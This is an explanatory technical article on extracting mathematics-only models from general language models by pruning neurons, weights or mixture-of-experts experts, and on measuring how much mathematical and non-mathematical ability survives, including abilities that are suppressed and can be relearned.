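# Extracting a standalone mathematics-only model from a general language model

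## What a mathematics-only model would have to be

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The strongest mathematical reasoners of 2026 are general language models, which learned mathematics along with everything else in their training text, including organic chemistry and ways of breaking into a server. Extracting a mathematics-only model means deriving a smaller or narrower model (the extracted model) from a general one (the source model). The extracted model must run without the source model, still do mathematics, and have lost the other abilities. Any non-mathematical ability that remains, visible or hidden, is residual capability. An engineer can attempt the extraction by deleting parts of the source model, training a new model to imitate the source model, or retraining the source model so that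 its mathematical ability sits in parts that can be separated from the rest.

### The motive: proofs that a machine checks

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI give the clearest reason to want such a model. They depend on a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For a power grid or an operating system, such proofs would be far too long for people to write, so an AI has to search for them. A proof checker, such as the kernel of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, then accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British public research programme, Ammann assigns the difficult search to the AI and keeps the checker small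 and trusted.

Under this arrangement, the checker rejects a false proof no matter what wrote it. The proofs it accepts are therefore sound even if the prover is dishonest or poorly understood, but the checker offers no protection against anything else the prover might do. The prover's job requires mathematical skill and, hopefully, little else. A model that could only prove theorems would also be less alarming to copy, sell or run unattended than an equally skilled general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) argue more broadly in *On the creation of narrow AI* that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand and verify.

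An alternative to extraction is to build a narrow prover from the start. Google DeepMind came close to this with AlphaProof, a system around a network of 3 billion parameters that learned from code and mathematical text and then from its own attempts at Lean proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. General models have since moved ahead of many specialists. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 280 single proof steps from mathematical analysis, with eight attempts at each. The general models solved 65 to 88% of the steps and the specialised provers 36 to 40%. The comparison favours the general models, since the provers had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on the complete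 exercises two of the general models did no better than the best prover. But *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) put a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inside a program that organises proof search, gave it no special training in proving, and obtained Lean proofs of all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

Some evidence also suggests that narrow training can fail outright. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to report whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits was odd or even. None of 40 networks trained on that task alone succeeded within two billion examples, but 27 of 40 did when the training mix also contained four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and AlphaProof is a reason not to rely too heavily on this result. Still, if networks can learn some mathematical skills only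 from a broad training mix, building a narrow model may require training a general one first.

The research funder ARIA has cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI of this kind. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme Ammann now describes, made the decision because he expected frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities by default. Ammann says £18 million moved to verification tools. If Dalrymple is right, the provers in a checked-proof system will be general models that also contain dangerous knowledge, unless someone extracts the mathematics into a separate model. That would weaken the case for building a specialised model from scratch, but not the safety case for extracting one from a general model.

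### The parts of a model

An extracted model has to differ from the general model in its weights, the numbers that are learned in training and then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each input. Altering the general model's activations while it runs can block an ability, but the ability remains in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can remove the block.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token the network carries a list of some thousands of numbers, the residual stream, up through the stack, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens: to complete "17 + 25 =", the position where the answer belongs has to receive both numbers. The other half of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and consists of thousands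 of neurons. In its simplest form an MLP changes the residual stream h to

h + Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ) vᵢ

where the weights wᵢ and bᵢ determine what neuron i responds to, σ is a fixed function that (roughly) passes positive values and suppresses negative ones, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds when it responds. Deleting neuron i strikes one term from the sum. Deleting an attention head likewise strikes one contribution from the layer's output. A deeper cut removes one of the numbers in the residual stream together with every weight that reads from it or writes to it, which Michaud and colleagues tried on the small open model Llama-3.2-1B.

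Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers have many MLPs, called experts, where an ordinary layer has one, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Ordinary training does not force an expert to serve a single subject, even though experts look like natural units to keep or delete. The same is true of neurons and attention heads, which look like natural units to a lesser degree. Researchers commonly find individual neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. When mathematics and another ability use the same weights or components, the two are entangled, and no choice of parts to delete will separate them completely.

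### Sufficiency, exclusion and durability

An extracted model has to meet three separate demands: it must still do the mathematics (sufficiency), be unable to do the rest (exclusion), and not easily regain the abilities it lost, for example after brief further training on a few hundred examples (durability). The source model meets only the first demand, while a network of random weights meets the other two but can't do mathematics. The difficult cases are models that meet two of the demands and can be mistaken for finished ones.

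Training on formal mathematics appeared to remove one other ability almost entirely from Goedel-Prover-V2, a Lean prover, though its makers were not trying to remove anything. They started with Qwen3-32B, a general model with public weights, and trained it on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the prover could still call outside software, such as a weather service or a database, in the correct format. Qwen3-32B had scored 89.4%. The prover scored 4.6% after this training, and the final version scored 18.1% after reinforcement learning on Lean.

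Chung and colleagues then trained the 4.6% version on 100 worked examples, repeated many times, in which a model searches a library of Lean theorems before writing a proof. The examples contained no weather services or databases and used a different call format. The score on general tool calls rose to 83.8%, but accuracy on questions where the right response is to call no tool fell from 95.8% to 21.7%, far below Qwen3-32B's 80%. Training on 18,000 examples restored no more of the tool-calling score than training on 100, which is hard to explain if the model was learning from nothing. Chung and colleagues conclude that specialisation had suppressed the ability without erasing it. The strength of that conclusion depends on how fast a model that had never called a tool would learn from the same examples, which is a comparison for relearning tests.

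### Deleting an ability and keeping only that ability

Much research on model editing studies how to remove one ability. Extraction means keeping one ability and removing the rest, and success at removing one ability does not imply success at extraction. Suppose a model answers two kinds of question: "What is 12 × 30?" and "How many grams do 30 moles of carbon weigh?" One group of neurons reads the question and picks out the quantities, a second multiplies, and a third stores atomic masses. The arithmetic question needs the first two groups, and the chemistry question needs all three.

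Removing either the multiplying neurons or the reading neurons is enough to delete arithmetic, because arithmetic fails if any step is missing. This shows that arithmetic requires the removed neurons. However, the multiplying neurons would produce nothing if run alone, because no quantities would reach them. To keep only arithmetic, an experimenter has to find the neurons for every step, and can then delete only the atomic masses. The remaining model is most of a chemistry solver, and it answers correctly again if the question includes "carbon weighs 12 grams per mole".

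Redundant mechanisms make a capability harder to remove but easier to keep. If a model can also multiply by repeated addition, removing arithmetic requires finding both mechanisms, while keeping it requires only one. Removing bioweapons knowledge also requires a description of that knowledge, which may leave something out. Extraction requires a description of mathematics instead, and should remove everything else by default, including dangers nobody thought to name. This is its main attraction, but entanglement threatens it because other abilities may survive along with the mathematics. When Michaud and colleagues pruned their small networks as much as they could while preserving one task, they could often still recover some performance on an unrelated task, though the amount varied considerably between training runs.

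### What counts as mathematics

The easy end of the range is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one of them, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, half the guests drink three cans each, two drink four and one drinks five, and the solver has to say how many are left. The main difficulty is understanding the question, and some problems also require everyday facts such as the number of days in a week. Language matters in the answer too. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters to give the answer with no written steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Code can replace some of that writing. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to answer the English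 questions with short Python programs, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.6% to 68.2%.

Competition problems need less everyday knowledge and much longer reasoning. Answers on the AIME, an American exam for strong secondary-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a grader can mark them without reading the argument. Olympiad and Putnam problems usually require a proof, and a competent reader must judge any proof written in prose.

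In a formal proof written in Lean, the statement and the argument are both code. A prover typically works by tactics, which are short commands that transform what remains to be shown, and Lean's kernel checks the result. A network that proposes tactics can read and write almost no English. AlphaProof's network, for example, receives the current state of a Lean proof and proposes the next tactic. Building it still required English. Its first training stage used about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and a separate Gemini-based model turned roughly a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million formal ones for its training.

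For general models, the hard part of formal proof is writing the code. On a set of Olympiad-style problems, Kung and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 128 attempts per problem, proved 20% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half in Lean. Giving the model a correct proof in prose changed neither figure, which supports their view that writing valid Lean is the bottleneck. Their search program raised the figures to 83.3% and 56.7%. It has the model sketch an argument in prose, translate it into Lean, revise it after error messages, and split off lemmas when it is stuck.

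The task therefore determines what an extracted model may keep. A GSM8K solver needs to understand English, while a Lean prover needs to program competently, a skill uncomfortably close to computer security. Tool use is a harder case. One might want to remove it because it helps a model act as an agent, but the 100 examples that restored it in Goedel-Prover-V2 also raised the share of problems solved on a university-level Lean test from 21.5% to 25.8%. Since GSM8K requires neither Lean nor long proofs, a method that preserves grade-school arithmetic may still ruin a prover.

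### Measuring what is kept

Guessing earns points on some tests and none on others, so raw scores before and after extraction are hard to compare. Chance-corrected retention puts them on one scale:

R = (extracted score − chance) / (source score − chance)

An R of 1 means the extracted model does as well as the source model, and an R of 0 means it does no better than guessing. Suppose a mathematics test and a biology test each have four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. The source model scores 85% in mathematics and 80% in biology, and the extracted model scores 70% and 30%. R is then (70 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.75 for mathematics and (30 − 25)/(80 − 25) ≈ 0.09 for biology. Dividing 30 by 80, without correcting for guessing, would have suggested that the extracted model kept more than a third of the source model's biology ability.

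Where guessing earns practically nothing, as with Lean proofs, R is the ratio of the two scores and can exceed 1. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, Qwen3-32B solved 14.3% and Goedel-Prover-V2, before its reinforcement learning, solved 84.0%. This gives an R of 5.9, because the training improved the model's mathematics as well as suppressing other abilities. The measure is useless when the source model scores near chance, and it is noisy on short tests. With 200 four-option questions, guessing alone scores at least 30% about one time in sixteen. A low R also describes only what a model does when asked. For example, the prover's R on tool calls rose from 0.05 to 0.94 after the 100 Lean examples.

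## Pruning a dense model down to its mathematics

The most direct way to extract a mathematics-only model is to delete the parts of the source model that it does not use for mathematics. Pruning methods are well developed because engineers have long used them to reduce the compute needed to run networks. But that kind of pruning aims to preserve abilities such as answering biology questions, which extraction should remove.

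In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the shape of the network alone. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, so the model becomes physically smaller. Either way, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose examples of the target ability, such as GSM8K problems, and preferably some contrast examples, such as everyday conversations. The examples used for scoring form the calibration set, which often has only a few hundred members.
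2. Run the model on the calibration set and score how much each weight, neuron or layer matters.
3. Delete the parts with the lowest scores, all at once or in rounds.
4. Train the remaining network on the target for a while. This recovery training repairs some of the damage.
5. Test the result on mathematics and on everything else.

Many pruning papers skip the second half of step 5, or carry it out in the hope that the other abilities have survived.

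### How to score the parts

The scores differ in what they count as important. Wanda, whose name is short for "weights and activations", multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the signal that reaches it:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ connects input j to neuron i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over the calibration text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 30 scores 3, so it outranks a weight of 1 on an input of norm 2. Wanda takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the calibration text. However, it can't detect when a strong signal is irrelevant to the answer.

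Michaud and colleagues measure the effect on the output directly. They take a group g of weights, such as all those going into and out of one neuron, and compare the model's loss L (its error in predicting the next token) with and without the group:

s_g = | E[ L(θ) − L(θ₋g) ] |

θ stands for all the weights, θ₋g for the same weights with group g set to zero, and E for the average over examples of the target. This is the ablation score. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons, and an exact score for each would require a separate run over the data. The gradient offers a shortcut, since it gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight:

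ŝ_g = | Σ_{i∈g} (∂L/∂θᵢ) · θᵢ |

One gradient computation is enough to estimate the scores of every group. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the weights reach zero. This assumption is tolerable for neurons, where the logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 on a batch of Python code. For dimensions of the residual stream, the correlation was 0.05, so the estimate is nearly useless there.

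None of these formulas uses contrast data. A neuron that handles English grammar will score well on word problems, and it should, because the model needs it to read them. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, instead ask whether a neuron is more active on mathematics than on other text. Their selectivity score for neuron n is

Sₙ = (μ_target − μ_contrast) / (σₙ + ε)

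where the two μ are the neuron's average activation, ignoring sign, on each kind of prompt, σₙ is its standard deviation over all prompts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A negative score marks a candidate for deletion. Siam and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this. A neuron that averages 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation may get the same score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active in mathematics.

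Contrast data can also serve the opposite purpose. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, score each weight's importance on both general and specialised text, sort the weights into shared and exclusive groups, and combine the scores so that a specialised ability survives compression. Extracting a mathematics-only model should protect weights that matter for general text only if they also matter for mathematics.

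Group lasso is a training penalty that prepares a network for pruning:

R(θ) = Σ_g √( Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ² )

The network trains on the target ability with the loss L + λR, where R is the penalty and λ sets its strength. Each group's penalty is proportional to the overall size of its weights, so the push toward zero does not weaken as the group shrinks. Groups that the target ability hardly uses go almost to zero, and deleting them afterwards does little harm.

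### Cutting neurons from a mathematics model

Siam and colleagues tried the selectivity score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They recorded activations on 800 GSM8K problems and, for contrast, on 800 reading-comprehension prompts and 800 everyday conversations. They then deleted the same share of neurons from every MLP, choosing the least selective, and did not prune the attention heads. For recovery training they used the 7,500 GSM8K training problems and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to the weights. They also counted outputs that repeated themselves or failed to stop.

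| Neurons cut | GSM8K after the cut | GSM8K after recovery | Runaway outputs after the cut | Runaway outputs after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.5% | – | 0.5% | – |
| 10% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 27.5% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 80.6% | 99.7% | 22.8% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 99.6% | 18.1% |

Accuracy remains fairly high at 30% even though almost every output runs on, because the model often completes a correct answer before it starts repeating symbols. The smaller 1.5B version lost more accuracy, falling from 84.0% to 22.4% at the deepest cut, and recovery training brought it back only to 51.3%.

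Two controls show that the score tracks how much mathematics depends on a neuron. Random deletion, tried with two seeds, reduced accuracy more than selective deletion at every level. Deleting the most math-selective neurons did far more damage, leaving the models close to failure at about 5% and completely unable to do the task near 10%. But this second control shows only that mathematics requires those neurons, not that they are sufficient. Deleting the 35% of neurons that scored as least mathematical lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37 percentage points, and fine-tuning restored fewer than half of those points.

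The experiment has two larger weaknesses as evidence about extraction. First, the starting model was already a mathematics specialist, so the result may not carry over to a general source model. Second, Siam and colleagues tested other abilities without checking whether the answers were right. They used automatic measures to compare the meaning of the pruned model's answers on the contrast tasks with that of the original model's answers. Selective pruning reduced the similarity more than random pruning did, while deleting the math-selective neurons left it fairly stable. This is decent evidence that the neurons differ in function, but poor evidence that the pruned model can no longer read or converse, because similarity also falls when a model gives a correct answer in different words, or gives the original answer and then fails to stop.

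### Weights that only mathematics needs

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, did start from general models. They computed Wanda scores twice, once on GSM8K and once on a contrast set, which was either RACE (reading comprehension) or MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects). In every layer they took the top K% of weights on each list and subtracted one set from the other:

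T_math = TopK_math \ TopK_contrast

The subtraction leaves the weights that rank high for mathematics but not for the contrast task. Christ and colleagues set these weights to zero in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models. Performance on GSM8K collapsed in all five, while scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as they did after zeroing the same number of random weights. Without the subtraction, zeroing the top Wanda weights for mathematics destroyed the other abilities too.

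The finding seems robust. In the smallest Llama, the weights identified from two random samples of 100 or more examples overlapped by roughly 95%. Zeroing the weights found with GSM8K also ruined performance on other mathematics tests, including the much harder MATH set, but left scores on five tests of language and everyday reasoning mostly intact. Multiplying the same weights by 1.1 in the smaller models, or by 1.01 in the largest, raised GSM8K scores by 4 to 17%.

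In the smallest Llama, with K at 15%, the math-specific weights made up only 1.5% of the model when MMLU was the contrast and 1.8% when RACE was. They were spread about evenly over the layers, so no single layer can be extracted as the mathematical one. Siam and colleagues found that early layers were more associated with the contrast tasks and later layers with mathematics, but their model was already specialised.

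The math-specific weights could not run alone as a small mathematical module. Suppose a network has 100 weights, of which 15 rank highest on word problems and 15 rank highest on reading passages, with 13 on both lists. Only two weights are then specific to mathematics and two to reading. Solving a word problem also requires the 13 shared weights, which turn words into quantities, keep track of the question, and write out the answer.

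| Weights kept | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| all except the 2 math-specific ones | fails | works |
| only the 2 math-specific ones | fails | fails |
| the 15 that rank highest for mathematics | may work | 13 of its 15 main weights remain |
| all except the 2 reading-specific ones | works | fails |

The first row shows what Christ and colleagues did. The second is the supposed module, which fails because no quantities reach the two weights and nothing turns their output into words. The network in the third row may do mathematics, if the 85 low-ranking weights really are dispensable, but it also has most of what it needs to read. These proportions are realistic, because in the smallest Llama more than four-fifths of the weights that rank highest for mathematics also rank highest on the contrast task.

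The method in the last row removes only one named ability and keeps 98% of the network's weights, so it falls short of extraction. Removing chemistry or computer security the same way would require a contrast set for each. The procedure would then depend on a complete list of dangerous abilities, which extraction was meant to avoid.

### What survives outside mathematics

Several groups have pruned models with mathematical calibration data and then tested them on other subjects. The most relevant case is reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. Generic calibration text works badly for them. *Think Before You Prune* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 30% of Qwen3-8B on the basis of ordinary web text reduced its GSM8K score from 96.7% to below 10%. The paper's method, RESP, scores attention heads and neurons using gradients computed on solutions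 the model itself has written, and has the model write new solutions as pruning proceeds. With 40% removed, the model still scored 81.3%, against 3.6% with a structured version of Wanda. The paper tested only mathematics.

Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran the missing tests on RESP and on their own method, LayerTrim, in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*. LayerTrim finds the layers that change the residual stream least, then removes the neurons in their MLPs that add least to the output. It uses no contrast data or recovery training, and its calibration set is 24 solutions to 2024 AIME problems. The table gives chance-corrected retention, R, calculated from the scores that Lim and colleagues report after removing 7 of 40 layers' worth of weights. The AIME result combines the 2025 and 2026 exams. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level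 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Source model | Method | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | LayerTrim | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | RESP | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | LayerTrim | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | RESP | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Magistral-Small | LayerTrim | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
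| Magistral-Small | RESP | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

LayerTrim preserves programming better than the mathematics that guided the cut, and it also preserves most of the science. A deeper cut gives a worse result for Magistral-Small. With 9 layers' worth of weights removed, R is 0.32 for AIME, 0.52 for GPQA-Diamond and 0.81 for HumanEval, so trying to extract mathematics from this model would leave it fairly good at programming but bad at mathematics.

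The most encouraging row is RESP on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which keeps four-fifths of the mathematics and only a fifth of the science. Lim and colleagues count the lost science against RESP, but extraction aims to remove it. Unfortunately, the model may still have the scientific knowledge. After the deeper cut, it scores 15.7% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because it fails to give a usable answer to many of the questions, for instance because its solutions never end.

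Lim and colleagues also found that attention tolerates far less pruning than the MLPs do. Removing about 1.5 billion parameters from the MLPs of Qwen3-14B lowered its score on the 2025 AIME from 72.2% to 62.2%, while removing about as many from the attention heads lowered it to zero. LayerTrim therefore keeps all the attention heads, which move information between tokens for all subjects.

Deleting single weights allows a finer selection. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) zeroed 60% of the weights in two general models with SparseGPT, a method that uses a calibration set to keep each layer's output close to the original. The choice of calibration text affected which abilities survived. Calibrated on web text, Qwen2.5-7B kept 26% of its original score in mathematics, 6% in code and 76% on general text (trivia questions and guessing the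 last word of a passage). Calibrated on mathematics problems, it kept 79%, 39% and 54%, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 52%, 20% and 46%. So even with most of the weights gone, about half of the general ability remained after calibration on mathematics. With 30% of its weights zeroed, the Llama model kept an average of 98% of its scores across mathematics, code, common sense and general text, so lighter cuts exclude almost nothing.

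Code benefited from mathematical calibration in both models, which suggests that code and mathematics share weights. Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025) found the same link in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, where they used Wanda to zero half the weights of four models. Models pruned for mathematics did comparatively well on code, and models pruned for code did comparatively well on mathematics. Commonsense reasoning survived about equally well whatever the calibration set. In Gemma-7B, the surviving weights were more similar between two mathematical calibration sets than between a mathematical set and a translation set, which they take as evidence that different subjects use different regions of the model. That may be true of some weights, but the commonsense scores suggest that every version keeps a large common core.

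Better pruning methods may make exclusion harder. *WUSPruner* (2026) reports pruning Qwen3.5-9B by 25%, with mathematics and code as calibration data. The average score over six tests of knowledge and common sense fell from 69.3% to 49.1% with the paper's new method, 43.5% with a structured version of Wanda, and 35.4% with SliceGPT, an older method. The pruned models' scores correspond to R values of about 0.50, 0.36 and 0.16. The paper presents the highest score as an advantage because its goal is compression.

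Pruning also often damages mathematics first. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, cut Llama3-8B by 25% to suit various languages, subjects and tasks, and on average R was 0.78 for MMLU but 0.63 for GSM8K. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, found a more extreme case when they removed whole layers from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images as well as text, choosing the layers that did least on mathematical prompts. With a quarter of the eligible layers gone, accuracy on competition problems fell from 73.5% to 25.7%, while accuracy on illustrated science questions fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. The recovery training contained as many general examples as mathematical ones. The general examples must have helped the science score,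 but the mathematical ones did not prevent the collapse in mathematics. A likely reason is that one bad step can spoil a long solution, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only a single letter.

### Entanglement and recovery training

Training with a group lasso penalty can reduce the overlap before pruning. Michaud and colleagues tried it on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, where ordinary pruning for one family often left the other partly recoverable. They tested for recovery by training the pruned networks for 1,000 more steps, which is too few to learn the composite task from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the mechanism had survived. When they trained with the penalty for 10,000 steps on the wanted task alone before pruning, they could remove more neurons without losing that task, and the unwanted task did not recover at any level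 of pruning.

This is real exclusion, but the conditions were favorable. The two families of tasks depended on different input bits, so a network could lose one without getting worse at the other. Group lasso preserves whatever the target task uses, and solving word problems uses a great deal of English, so pruning for them would preserve that English too.

Michaud and colleagues used more natural data to compare pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. The first task was to recognise only the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numerals, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network needed less data for a given size than either alternative. It could also reach smaller sizes, since the other methods did not reliably pass 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

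The second test was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B and gave it recovery training on Python files. For comparison, they trained new networks of various sizes on the same kind of files, either directly or to imitate the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models predicted Python substantially better. They call the finding tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each size. The comparison also leaves out the original training of Llama-3.2-1B, which is fair if a general model already exists, as it does in extraction. Group lasso helped less here than in the toy networks. It made the model easier to prune but slightly raised its loss, and pruning without it and then retraining seemed more efficient.

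The most awkward result for extraction is that, after a moderate amount of recovery training, deleting random neurons and residual-stream dimensions worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest gradient scores. In one comparison, with half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream gone, the two pruned models had almost the same loss by the time the one pruned by score had caught up with the unpruned model. Using the scores only lowered the loss earlier in recovery. This does not contradict Siam and colleagues, who compared their method with random pruning before any recovery training. But a good result after recovery is not evidence that pruning separated Python from everything else. If keeping a random half of the neurons works about as well, the remaining parts are a sample of the general model, and any other abilities are removed only when recovery training overwrites them.

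Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, which they name as a limitation. They also note that success may depend on what general ability consists of. If a large model is a collection of task-specific mechanisms, the mathematical ones should be transferable without the rest. If its skill comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model of equal strength may be very hard to make by pruning or any other method.

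## Keeping only the experts that mathematics uses

A mixture-of-experts model seems easier to cut down than a dense one. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, has 256 experts in most of its layers, and the router picks eight of them for each token. If mathematics keeps using the same experts, an engineer can delete the others without retraining. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, EASY-EP, in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They wanted to fit the model on one server instead of two, but they also tested a mathematics-only version on other subjects.

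### How EASY-EP scores an expert

The method needs 25 worked problems and one pass through the model:

1. Take 25 problems from the 2023 AIME and have the full model solve them. The problems and the model's own solutions form the calibration set.
2. Run the model over this text. In each layer, for every token t and every expert i that the router picks, record the gate value gᵢₜ (the weight the router gives that expert) and the expert's output eᵢₜ.
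3. Multiply the gate value by the size of the output: cᵢₜ = gᵢₜ · ‖eᵢₜ‖.
4. Measure how much the layer's experts together change the token: sₜ = 1 − cos(hₜ, h̃ₜ), where hₜ is the residual stream before the experts add to it and h̃ₜ is the residual stream afterwards.
5. Add up the products over all tokens, Iᵢ = Σₜ cᵢₜ · sₜ, and keep the 128 or 64 experts with the highest totals in each layer.

Suppose expert A has a gate value of 0.3 and an output of size 2, while expert B has a gate value of 0.1 and an output of size 10. Then c is 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B. On a token that the layer barely changes, with a cosine of 0.98, A scores 0.012 and B scores 0.020. If A also processes a token that the layer changes a lot, with a cosine of 0.7, it gains another 0.18, which brings its total to 0.192, well above B's 0.020.

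Both corrections to the gate value improve accuracy. With 64 experts kept per layer, DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.7% on the 2024 AIME when experts were ranked by gate value alone. Adding the output size raised this to 65.3%, adding the token weighting instead raised it to 70.0%, and using both raised it to 72.8%.

The calibration text matters even more. With 128 experts kept, calibrating on problems with solutions gave 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 66.0% for problems alone, 29.3% for mathematical text of the kind used in pretraining, and zero for general web text. So EASY-EP finds the experts that DeepSeek-R1 uses while writing long solutions to competition problems, a narrower group than the experts it uses for mathematics in general. Within competition mathematics, the choice is fairly stable. When Dong and colleagues ranked experts by gate value on four sets of problems, any two lists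 of 128 shared at least 84% of their experts.

The extracted model keeps unchanged the attention heads, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The general model uses all of these parts for every subject.

### The mathematics-only half on other subjects

Half the experts are enough to maintain performance in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.1% on the 2024 AIME with all 256 experts per layer, 79.2% with 128 and 72.8% with 64. The two-point gain means little on an exam of 30 problems. Other methods also roughly maintain accuracy on easier problems. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports 89.8% on GSM8K for Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts, against 89.1% for the full model.

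The next table shows how DeepSeek-R1 performed outside mathematics with only the half of its experts selected by calibrating on mathematics. R is chance-corrected retention, calculated from Dong and colleagues' scores. The last column gives their result for a random half of the experts.

| Test | Full model | Mathematics half | R | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.03 | 8.3% |
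| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 63.3% | 46.1% | 0.73 | 21.0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 70.9% | 46.9% | 0.48 | 35.0% |
| Medical licensing questions | 92.7% | 46.4% | 0.32–0.36 | 57.7% |
| Finance questions | 82.1% | 58.2% | 0.58 | 0.0% |
| Operating-system agent tasks | 40.5% | 3.5% | 0.09 | 7.6% |

The medical questions come in a four-option version, which gives an R of 0.32, and a five-option version, which gives 0.36. The finance figure assumes four options.

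This cut is more selective than the one LayerTrim made in dense models, but it is still far from excluding everything except mathematics. The model keeps half of DeepSeek-R1's ability in graduate science and nearly three-quarters of its programming ability, so it is still a general model, somewhat weaker overall but excellent at mathematics.

The random half helps separate the effect of which experts were kept from the effect of deleting so many. Choosing experts for mathematics preserved less medical performance than choosing at random, but more performance in science and programming. Choosing for other subjects also preserved some mathematical performance. A half chosen on science questions still scored 64.6% on the AIME, although a half chosen on programming scored only 38.0%.

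A half model calibrated on mathematics has plenty of room for other abilities, so lack of room does not explain its losses. When Dong and colleagues averaged the expert scores from all six subjects, a single half model reached 75.9% on the AIME, 70.4% on GPQA-Diamond, 91.2% in medicine and 34.2% on the agent tasks. This shows that 128 experts per layer can hold most of DeepSeek-R1's abilities. A quarter model has less room and still scores 72.8% on the AIME, but Dong and colleagues tested mathematics-calibrated models on other subjects only with 128 experts per layer.

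Pruning for biomedicine gives similar results, with mathematics now among the unwanted abilities. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) applied six scoring methods to four models. Performance on biomedical text mostly held up until about half the experts were gone, while performance on general tests started falling with the first cut. After EASY-EP removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B, the model's combined score on instruction-following, grade-school mathematics, programming and academic knowledge was 0.69. Adding general examples to the calibration set raised it to 0.92 and hardly changed the score on biomedical questions (0.84 before, 0.83 after). Leaving other subjects out of the calibration set therefore weakens the model in those subjects, with almost no effect on the target subject.

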